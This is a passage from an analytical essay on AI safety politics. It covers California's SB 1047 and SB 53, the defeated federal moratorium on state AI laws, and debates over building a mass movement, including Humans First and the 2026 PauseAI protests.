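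Many effective altruists praised the story, and one reported that it had gone over unusually well with skeptical friends. They objected mainly to the word "capitalism." They argued that the Soviet Union had built nuclear and biological weapons without a profit motive and had handled them no more safely, and that China's government promotes AI for security and national power. Lovely replied that he had described the world as it was, in which private companies led the field. He argued that a company gains by replacing its workers, while a government also has to worry about the resulting unrest.

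Lovely conceded more to Robinson, saying that commercial rivalry had caused many of the recent dangers but that the deeper cause was competition in general, including between countries. This concession suggests that an alliance with socialists would address only part of the problem. Taxes, unions and regulation can weaken competition among American companies, but they do little about a race between the United States and China, which Lovely wanted to address with a treaty.

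### What SB 1047 required

By then, safety advocates and an economic-justice group were preparing to work on the same bill, California's SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat who later ran for Congress, introduced it on February 7, 2024.

The bill applied to very few models. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill also covered companies that adapted such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, at a cost above $10 million. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the targets as models so advanced that none were yet known to exist.

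The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm." This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on the same scale by an AI that acted with little human supervision, if its conduct would be a crime for a person. This last category resembled loss of control, but did not require the AI to resist correction.

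Before training a model, developers had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan explaining how they would test it and when they would shut it down. They had to publish the plan, with trade secrets and sensitive details removed. Before releasing the model, they had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and they could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would check their compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not punish employees who took concerns to the state. Companies that rented out large clusters of computers had to identify their biggest customers.

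The liability rules drew the most attention. The committee's version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Amendments in August replaced this with "reasonable care." In a guide to the bill, thezvi stressed that this is the ordinary standard in American negligence law. For most violations, the Attorney General could sue only after harm had occurred or when a threat to public safety was imminent. The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum fine at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones.

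Suppose a company spent $200 million on computing to train a model, and criminals used the model to shut down a power grid, causing $600 million in damage. The state would have to show that the company had been careless, for instance by skipping a test that its competitors performed. The fine for a first violation could not exceed $20 million, though the Attorney General could also seek damages. If the company had taken reasonable care, it would owe nothing under the bill.

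### The sponsors and their aims

In California, a "sponsor" is an outside organization that helps write a bill and campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement. Encode Justice, later renamed Encode AI, was a youth organization that had first worked on algorithmic discrimination and then moved toward catastrophic risk. Economic Security California Action belonged to a national network that another Facebook cofounder, Chris Hughes, had helped start and that was best known for promoting guaranteed income.

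Economic Security California Action was a full partner in the campaign and particularly wanted CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. When the bill passed the state Senate in May by 32 votes to 1, the group put CalCompute in the subheading of its statement (Economic Security California Action, 2024). Few people outside large companies can afford the computers that advanced AI needs. A public cluster would let universities, start-ups and community groups do some advanced AI work without renting machines from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

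The difference in emphasis was still plain in August, when the Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, the two speakers on the Center for AI Safety's side talked about tests, guardrails and critical harm. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action talked about Big Tech's "outsized influence and unchecked power" and also mentioned preventing serious harm. Neither of the safety speakers mentioned public computing or corporate power.

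The demands were compatible, partly because CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, was modest. SB 1047 would have set up a planning process for the cluster without guaranteeing the money to build it. The planners' first task would have been to study how to deploy large models safely, which suited the safety groups. Some of those groups would have found a large public cluster harder to accept, because it would have added to the world's supply of computers for training AI.

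Unions supported the bill too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* counted "a host of" technology companies and labor organizations among the bill's supporters. SAG-AFTRA, which had won rules on digital replicas in its 2023 strike, urged Newsom to sign it. The bill did not cover actors' likenesses or pay, so the union probably acted out of a general distrust of AI companies. That September, Newsom signed two other bills that gave performers new protection against unauthorized replicas.

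### Khanna and the Democratic opposition

Trade associations led the opposition. They included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group with ties to Democrats. OpenAI, Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

Opposition from California Democrats in Congress did more to divide the left. Ro Khanna, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said in August 2024 that he favored regulating AI but thought this bill would be ineffective and would hurt small businesses and innovation. He and seven other House Democrats, including Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, then wrote to Newsom in support of a veto. Nancy Pelosi also publicly opposed the bill.

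The eight representatives applied the distraction argument to SB 1047, complaining that the bill was preoccupied with hypothetical existential risks and extreme misuse and neglected misinformation, discrimination and the displacement of workers. They were right about the bill's subject, but their argument was weaker as a reason for a veto, because the bill did not repeal or delay any protection for workers, and the legislature passed several bills on present harms in the same session.

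Khanna's worry about small businesses had some basis. The bill's rules would have applied to hardly any of them, since they rarely spend $100 million on training a model, but many build products on models that a large company has released for anyone to download and modify. If Meta had stopped releasing such models in California for fear of a lawsuit, these businesses would have lost a free component of their products. The Assembly committee's assurance that downloaded models would contain no "kill switch" did not address this risk.

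### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security." He also thought it was too strict because it applied the same standards to a large model's "most basic functions" as to its use in dangerous settings. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems do.

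These objections would lead to different laws. Addressing the first would mean covering more companies, including the small ones that critics of SB 1047 wanted to protect, while addressing the second would mean regulating uses, such as a hospital's or a bank's, rather than developers. thezvi argued against the second approach because nobody can enforce limits on how people use a powerful model once a developer has built and released it unsafely. Newsom's approach makes sense for harms that depend on the setting, such as biased lending, but it would do little about a model that breaks out of its test environment before it has any customers.

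Supporters explained the veto in two ways. In Jacobin, Lovely blamed a pressure campaign by the technology industry. He also told Robinson that Newsom might have signed if he had believed a catastrophe was reasonably likely to happen before he ran for president. Both explanations may be true, but they lead to different strategies. Safety advocates needed allies with votes and organization to counter industry pressure, but needed to convince Newsom himself if he doubted the danger. Wiener took the more populist line, calling the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations," according to GZERO Media.

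### SB 53, the law that passed

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report to turn a smaller bill, SB 53, into a successor to the vetoed bill. Encode AI co-sponsored it with Economic Security California Action and a newer safety group, the Secure AI Project (Encode AI, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
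|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report on new models |
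| Shutdown and outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and does not set a standard for how safe a company's models must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in July 2025 that developers have to say "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Companies that had already published such plans could comply without changing much, but they could no longer quietly abandon them.

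Amendments late in the session weakened the bill. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept some assessments of internal models confidential. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Another amendment barred California's cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. The sponsors accepted this limited preemption of local rules in the same year that they were fighting federal preemption of state laws.

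Labor groups, safety groups and Anthropic all supported the final bill. It kept SB 1047's protection for employees who report dangers and its public computing cluster, CalCompute, which was Economic Security California Action's favorite provision. It dropped the provisions the safety groups most wanted, the rule against releasing dangerous models and the large fines. CalCompute may have survived because it threatened nobody's business and was still only a plan that depended on future budgets.

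Unions had less success with the bill they most wanted, SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. The California Labor Federation sponsored it, but Newsom vetoed it two weeks after he signed SB 53, despite labor's support for AI safety.

### The proposed ban on state AI laws

Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states and localities from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. SB 53 was still before the California legislature, and the clause could have made it unenforceable.

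Republicans were using a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority but requires every provision to affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funding. According to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), states that enforced AI laws would have risked losing federal funds for AI infrastructure and broadband.

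Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the ban was the top priority for major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and that Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. Companies argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow them down and help China.

The coalition against the ban was much wider than the one behind SB 1047. Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, counted 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups, along with faith leaders, child-safety experts and conservative governors. The AFL-CIO and the Teamsters joined to protect state rules on workplace automation and surveillance. Safety advocates, including Encode and the Future of Life Institute, saw the states as the only governments likely to regulate the most advanced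 models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed the ban in *The New York Times*.

Republican opponents had their own reasons, which The Markup (2025) listed as deepfakes, lost jobs and the rights of state governments. Marsha Blackburn represented Tennessee, which had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the budget bill, then threatened to vote against it if it came back from the Senate with the ban, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

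Cruz nearly split this coalition. On the last weekend of June, he and Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. The deal offered child-safety groups and the music industry much of what they wanted, but left unions and AI safety advocates with nothing. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the compromise did "nothing to protect kids" and gave AI and social media companies a new shield against lawsuits.

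Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis attacked the deal from the right. According to TechYes' *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill*, their day of "furious backlash" was the main reason Blackburn abandoned it. She joined Cantwell on an amendment to remove the ban altogether, which passed 99–1 before dawn on July 1, 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

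Fewer senators wanted states to regulate AI than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the ban once he knew he had lost. Democrats and their independent allies held 47 seats, so opponents of the ban needed only four Republicans. Left-wing populists and safety advocates could not have won those four votes on their own. Bannon, the Republican governors and Blackburn's musicians had more influence over Republican senators. Afterwards the left described the result in populist terms, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said Congress would not "pad the pockets of Big Tech billionaires."

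### Later attempts at preemption

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn, seeking to put preemption in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. State officials from both parties, child-safety groups and right-wing populists objected once more, and the leaders left it out in early December.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome and threatened to withhold some of the remaining broadband money from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to write a preemption bill for Congress, and in March 2026 the White House published recommendations for one.

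Under the December order, the future bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own use of AI. These exemptions covered some of the most popular causes in the coalition that had won in July. A parents' group or a county fighting a data center would have less to fear from such a bill, but laws like SB 53 were not exempt. States kept legislating anyway, including Illinois with its AI safety bill in 2026.

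### Why blocking a law was easier

Opponents of the ban only had to agree that it should be voted down. A union official, a conservative governor and a researcher who feared human extinction could each oppose it to protect a different state law, without having read or liked the laws the others were protecting. Agreement was harder for SB 1047 because its sponsors had to settle which models to cover, what counted as harm and how large the fines should be. Each choice gave someone, including friendly politicians like Khanna, a reason not to support the bill.

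The breadth of the original ban also helped hold the coalition together in July 2025. The ban covered almost every kind of AI law, so almost everyone who had worked on one had something to lose. When Cruz offered exemptions, the coalition nearly lost Blackburn within days. The December order did not repeat the mistake of covering so much.

American lawmaking also favors a measure's opponents, who can win by stopping it at any stage. Opponents of preemption needed to defeat the clause only once. SB 1047 passed both chambers of the California legislature by wide margins, but its supporters still lost because the governor vetoed it.

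SB 1047 is poor evidence that partners with different aims cannot agree on a program. Its three sponsors stayed together from the first vote to the veto and issued a joint statement afterwards, and two of them went on to sponsor SB 53. Pursuing a positive program did not split them, but they gave up parts of it until the final law mostly required companies to provide documents.

The wider coalition of 2025 never had to agree on a federal framework for AI. Cantwell welcomed the 99–1 vote as a chance to write one that "accelerates U.S. leadership," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Many safety advocates wanted a framework that would slow the most advanced development, unions wanted limits on automation, and the governors wanted the federal government to leave their states alone.

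## 2025–2026: The AI safety community debates a mass movement and its allies

Public opposition that safety advocates had not organized contributed significantly to the Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban on state AI laws. In the following months, the advocates debated whether to organize such opposition themselves. In September 2025 Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, urged them not to. Yudkowsky and Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, PauseAI's campaigns were growing, and MATS, a training program for safety researchers, had begun steering young people into movement-building. Leicht thought the effort was well funded and likely to do more harm than good. He objected to a movement deliberately built by donors and professionals, so his arguments are weaker against citizens who organize themselves.

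### Why some advocates wanted a movement

In spring 2026, Celia Ford argued in Transformer that the AI safety community should involve ordinary people. She wrote that it had relied on a few well-connected experts to get AI regulated behind closed doors, and that this was not working. Alys Key had listed some of the disappointments in the same publication a few months earlier. Biden's executive order was gone, and the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US who had worked in environmental policy, told Key that climate campaigners learned decades ago not to let industry set the narrative. He said some safety advocates still sorted AI companies into good and bad.

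Insiders had similar doubts. About two years earlier, 17 prominent safety experts surveyed about their community's mistakes had complained mainly that it was too insular and its arguments too theoretical. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, asked his colleagues to imagine that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

Some effective altruists proposed recruiting in unions, churches and town halls. They concluded from SB 1047 that moderation had gained them nothing, since AI companies had fought even a fairly light bill. They wanted experienced organizers to train safety advocates, and they thought correcting people about data centers' water use wasn't worth the lost goodwill. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, founded in 2026, takes a similar approach. Its first members included an effective altruism group at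 Carnegie Mellon University, the Pitt Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each.

Expert persuasion had some success. SB 53 became law, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models with staff from the leading laboratories. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so advocates who see transparency as a useful start could be fairly content with working through insiders, while those who wanted a pause had gained little. Leicht himself admitted to Transformer that insiders were bad at explaining the danger to everyone else, and said he had no solution.

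### Fixed demands and invisible progress

Leicht argued that a movement needs stable demands, but experts' views on which rules would help keep changing with the technology. By 2025, a movement formed around a pause at GPT-4's level of ability, or around a legal threshold of 10^25 training calculations, would have been campaigning for something unworkable. A small group of specialists can drop such a demand quickly, but people who have marched for it may see the change as a betrayal, and arguments over a new demand can split them. The demands that safety groups were making in 2025, such as transparency and protection for whistleblowers, were too modest to rally a crowd.

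His example was the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united voters with many different grievances around a single demand, and he thought it could not easily have moved them to another. This is not a good example, because Nigel Farage, who led the UK Independence Party before the referendum, later brought many of the same voters to Reform UK. That party won about 14% of the vote in the 2024 general election.

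Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, chose to stick to one demand. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) calls the group's name a safeguard because it contains the main demand, a global pause under an international agency that would decide when development could safely resume. PauseAI leaves treaty drafts and enforcement details to specialists such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This answers much of the objection, since a call for a pause still applies when technical thresholds change. It is less useful to a politician who asks exactly what the law should forbid. Leicht expected such politicians to offer a weaker measure that also counted as regulating AI, and a movement with a vague program would find it hard to refuse.

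Progress would also be hard to measure. Road-safety campaigners could count deaths, which let them move from seat belts to car design or speed limits without seeming to abandon their goal. There is no comparable figure for the risk of extinction. Leicht added that an apparent victory could make matters worse if, for example, companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally, where outsiders would know less about them.

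The climate movement is the usual model for an AI movement, but on this point it supports Leicht's case. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, told Transformer that the many climate groups stay united because they agree on an overall goal, to slow and reverse the heating. Anyone can check progress toward that goal by looking up the temperature. PauseAI UK tracks its own growth instead, and Miller reported that attendance at its protests had doubled about every seven months. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* objected that he had counted people whom another organization brought. Even an accurate count would measure only how many people are worried enough to march.

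### Movement capture

Leicht thought that a movement was likely to be captured because of whom it would have to recruit. Arguments about loss of control had reached magazine covers without producing a mass following, so organizers would need people angry about lost jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies in general. Those people would bring demands that were easier to explain and win than safety demands, and members would take up one of these whenever leaders had no good safety demand to offer. He expected an "everything bagel of populist commitments," especially with a populist presidential election approaching in 2028. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who had moved into AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with "a really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding" would overwhelm such an alliance.

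Alex McCoy, then at Humans First, called this attitude "anti-politics." He told Transformer that Congress would legislate on AI regardless, and that the organized constituencies that took part would shape the result. Ford added that an issue ranked so low among the public's concerns might need a coalition even to get on the agenda. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a nonprofit on AI risk, cares most about extinction but thinks advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination."

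Campaigning on related issues may not reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Ford wrote that loss of control is a natural extension of power concentration. A reader who replied to her essay at Transformer disagreed, arguing that losing control means an AI acts against the people overseeing it, while unemployment is a problem of governance. The reader is right that these problems differ. A law that compensated displaced workers would satisfy many members of a broad movement without making AI systems any less dangerous.

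McCoy has better evidence for his claim that staying out of coalitions does not protect the safety agenda. Safety groups lost the strictest provisions of SB 1047 because of industry opposition and a veto, while their economic-justice ally continued to support them.

### Donors and radicals

Opponents of a movement can also ask who paid for it, and a campaign that donors have created to look grassroots is often called astroturf. Leicht argued that 99 senators voted against the ban on state laws because they believed the opposition was genuine and the ban's supporters had no good answer to it. If safety donors had spent the previous year organizing the populist right, the ban's supporters could have traced the phone calls back to those donors. Senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where safety money went.

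Leicht advised funders to stay well away from movement-building. He argued that legislators care little about 5,000 activists in themselves and treat them as a sign of a mood shared by many more people, and that activists recruited by a donor are poor evidence of such a mood. He was answering the usual objection that a vote counts no matter who recruited the voter.

He also worried that the public would blame experts for what protesters did. Few people outside the field know its arguments, so a protester on the news may shape their view of everyone who works on AI safety. The influence of a movement's most confrontational members on its moderates is known as the radical flank effect. The radicals may help the moderates by drawing attention to a problem, or hurt them by disgusting the public.

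Rogers cited Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, as a positive case. Most of the public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab credits the protests with raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. The evidence is suggestive at best, because British energy prices also rose steeply in those years, which gave people another reason to think about insulation.

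Leicht accepted that moderates can benefit, but only if people see them as clearly separate from the radicals. He doubted that AI safety groups could manage this when the same donors might be funding both. The association quickly became a problem for the Center for AI Safety after it hired Sherman as director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later because clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language.

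On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. In Transformer, Ford argued that the attack was a reason to build a larger movement. She wrote that decades of climate warnings had not led to the violence one might expect, and that political organizing gives angry people a better outlet. Her argument is plausible, but she offered no evidence that a larger movement would have restrained the suspect, who had reportedly already found the small movement around PauseAI.

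### Narrow groups as an alternative

Leicht preferred separate organizations, each with an identifiable membership and a limited subject. His model was Encode, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047 and had used its standing as a voice of young people to work on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Similar groups could represent workers worried about automation or artists worried about copyright. Each would be hard to capture because its popular cause would be its purpose from the start. A scandal in one would also do less harm to established safety organizations.

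Leicht wanted groups that outsiders would not see as mainly concerned with safety, but that would still give safety advocates "cloud cover and political muscle" in legislative fights. But if safety donors secretly funded an artists' group for this purpose, a journalist who found out could make a stronger accusation of astroturfing than anyone could make against an open protest movement. The plan works better when a group has its own members and aims before safety donors fund it.

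### The polarization argument

An alliance with the left could turn AI safety into a Democratic cause. In 2026 Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting. Safety advocates therefore need Republican votes to get national rules or a treaty with China. If voters associate the cause with Sanders, a Republican who supports it may look disloyal. The alliance could then lose more votes in Congress than it gains, because many left-wing legislators would probably vote for AI rules anyway.

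Left-wing allies might also expect support on other subjects, such as immigration enforcement or the war in Gaza. Each new position would drive away some people who agree with the movement only about AI. Critics call a movement that takes on every cause an "omnicause."

De Simone told Transformer that AI safety must avoid "at all costs" the kind of partisan divide that Americans have over climate change. Another reader of Ford's essay argued in a reply at Transformer that a purely left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing administration. The reader cited Trump supporters' role in the campaign against Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land as proof that populist conservatives can be decisive. The reader thought these conservatives would be horrified by mass unemployment, permanent dependence on government payments, and extinction if someone explained these dangers in their own terms.

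Voters had not yet split over AI along party lines when this debate took place. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* cites a 2025 Pew Research poll in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Sanders's campaign to halt data center construction did not obviously make Republicans more favorable to data centers. According to Boise State Public Radio's *Conservative group calls for transparency, local input on data centers* (2026), Pew found that 42% of Republicans thought data centers were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life, up from 24% in January.

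However, disliking a nearby building does not necessarily mean supporting a federal safety law. Politicians and donors can also divide before voters do, and there were signs that this was happening. Investors with influence over Trump, such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, opposed most restrictions on AI, and many people on their side regarded effective altruism as inherently left-wing.

Some advocates may be willing to accept polarization. If one party firmly adopts a cause, it can pass laws when it wins, as California's Democrats did with SB 53. But this is a poor plan for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years, and the other party can reverse the policies, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

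### Cross-party declarations

The Future of Life Institute tried to avoid the problem by recruiting from both sides. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama.

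A declaration with a wider range of principles followed on March 4, 2026. Hardin (2026) announced it for the institute in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* and said that faith groups, conservative media figures, labor unions and progressive organizations backed it. Attack of the Fanboy reports that the declaration's supporters include Bannon, Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the teachers' union president Randi Weingarten, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who comes from the AI ethics tradition.

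People with such different politics can sign the same lists because signing requires little of them. Bannon did not have to support Weingarten's union, and neither had to tell anyone how to vote. For the same reason, a senator has less to fear from a list of names than from an organization with members in every district. Humans First set out to be such an organization, with members from both sides.

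### Humans First

Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's program *War Room*, wanted a movement for conservatives and disaffected liberals who distrusted AI. He doubted that AI would bring collective ruin but thought the warning was compelling enough to build a movement on. According to Transformer, he began discussing the idea in summer 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety. Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organization in January 2026, and the center lent it start-up money.

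Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan group, with McCoy leading its left coalition and Amy Kremer leading its right one. Kremer had been an early organizer of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and had helped organize the rally before the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

A Spitfire News reporter attended one of the group's town halls that month, in a Manhattan church. More than fifty people came, some in Mamdani merchandise, and talked about jobs, chatbots and surveillance. The organizers promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their large investors, and McCoy said the fight had given him "weird bedfellows." The reporter noted that the group also supported Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill in Florida, which would stop children from having companion chatbot accounts without a parent's consent. Enforcing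 this would probably require companies to check adults' ages too, although nearly everyone in the church had said they were concerned about mass surveillance. The reporter also doubted that the left would have much say in how Republican officials enforced the laws it helped to pass.

The arrangement ended in April, when Humans First became a conservative organization with Kremer as its chair. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes her as saying the arrangement was a great idea in theory but that left and right "operate in completely different ways." Transformer reports that criticism from people close to Trump also seems to have played a significant role. Allen left because he wanted a group outside the parties. The left coalition was to become a separate organization, but McCoy left before the separation was complete.

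The criticism was close to what Leicht had predicted. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a vehicle of the effective altruist left. Schmad (2026) reported for Fox News, in *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion*, that the group had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its July protests. The Dossier had its own interest in the dispute, since its publisher, Jordan Schachtel, also advised Innovation Council Action, part of a network that promotes Trump's AI policy.

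Kremer did confirm the loan, telling Transformer that the group had not yet repaid it, but she declined to give the amount. She has denied taking money from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the outlet disclosed.

Even so, Humans First remained useful. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release, a stricter measure than any in SB 53.

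Its national day of protest in July also attracted people who clearly had their own grievances. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people demonstrated against a data center in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, already belonged to a local group fighting the project, and she learned only that day about Kremer's part in January 6. The protesters who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) relays Fox's finding that footage showed sparse crowds at five other protests.

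The group's later agenda is better evidence for Leicht's fear of capture. By October Humans First was on a 27-state bus tour, calling for local control over data centers, protection for electricity customers and an end to "corporate welfare for Big Tech." Tom Gaitens, an adviser, told Boise State Public Radio that communities should have a say and full information whether they accepted or rejected a data center. A town that approved one under those conditions would meet his demand while adding to the computing power available for AI. Kremer has also argued for AI safety in meetings with members of Congress, so the capture is not complete. But the organization, which grew out of the Center for AI Safety, was now led by right-wing populists and campaigning mainly on land use, power bills and subsidies.

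### The protests of early 2026

On February 28, 2026, AI safety campaigners marched in London with people who cared more about present harms. PauseAI UK organized the march with Pull the Plug, a new group whose founders included a co-founder of the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. The marchers demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, according to PauseAI (2026). Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition* put peak attendance at 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A participant's account in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) puts attendance in the "thousands."

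Illustrators came because they thought AI companies were stealing their work, and others came over data centers and water. One speaker, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could destroy humanity, found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and the mood "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing." According to Understanding AI, he accepted that groups with deep disagreements should work together on what they share, but did not feel that the other group was cooperating with him.

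Miller had expected complaints like this. Before the march, he wrote in *Joseph Miller's quick takes* that most people in AI safety favor broad protests in theory but have misgivings once they meet partners who do not emphasize existential risk. He therefore gave PauseAI its own sign-up page and demands. Afterwards he called the march a great success and said the two groups had turned out in equal numbers. If so, about 150 people came with PauseAI, still more than the few dozen at its protest the previous summer.

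Stop the AI Race, held in San Francisco on March 21, had a narrower aim. Its organizer, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that he wanted to reach Anthropic's employees rather than hold the largest possible anti-AI protest. He chose a demand they might accept, that the company agree to pause if all the others did. He had tried a similar approach in September 2025, when he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. Four months later, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered "I think so" when a journalist asked whether he would support such a pause. Trazzi counted the hunger strike as a success, though nobody can tell whether it influenced the answer.

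The conditional demand left out technical details of a pause that might have divided the crowd. About 200 people came, and most of those who spoke to Understanding AI worried mainly that AI would take over and kill people. Some speakers talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. Trazzi and others were pleased to have "Bernie on our side." Ford, who described the crowd in Transformer as mostly men and nearly all white, thought such hedged demands could rally only so many people. By comparison, hundreds had gone to a single planning meeting about a data center in Howell Township, Michigan, in September 2025.

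PauseAI UK marched through London again later in 2026 to demand a pause in the development of advanced AI. Hundreds of people attended, according to Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, and the marchers it quotes worried mainly about extinction. The crowd was roughly the size of February's joint march, although the news had become more frightening since then. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that after the break-in, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose to about 100 a week, then to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning.

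By then Pull the Plug had turned to direct action, which other AI campaigns reject. Its members disrupted a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking, and its organizers said an anonymous person in the AI industry was funding them. Miller had kept the two groups' names and demands separate, so PauseAI was less accountable for Pull the Plug's conduct.

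## What polls and message tests say about combining the concerns

The advocates who argued over a mass movement were partly guessing whether people who joined for everyday reasons would come to take the larger danger seriously. Polls and message tests can check some of this. But campaigners often use them to support three different claims: that a message wins agreement, changes votes, or builds support for a particular policy. A bookkeeper might agree that AI threatens her job and vote for a candidate who says so, yet have no opinion on whether the government should test new models before companies release them.

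### Eighteen messages

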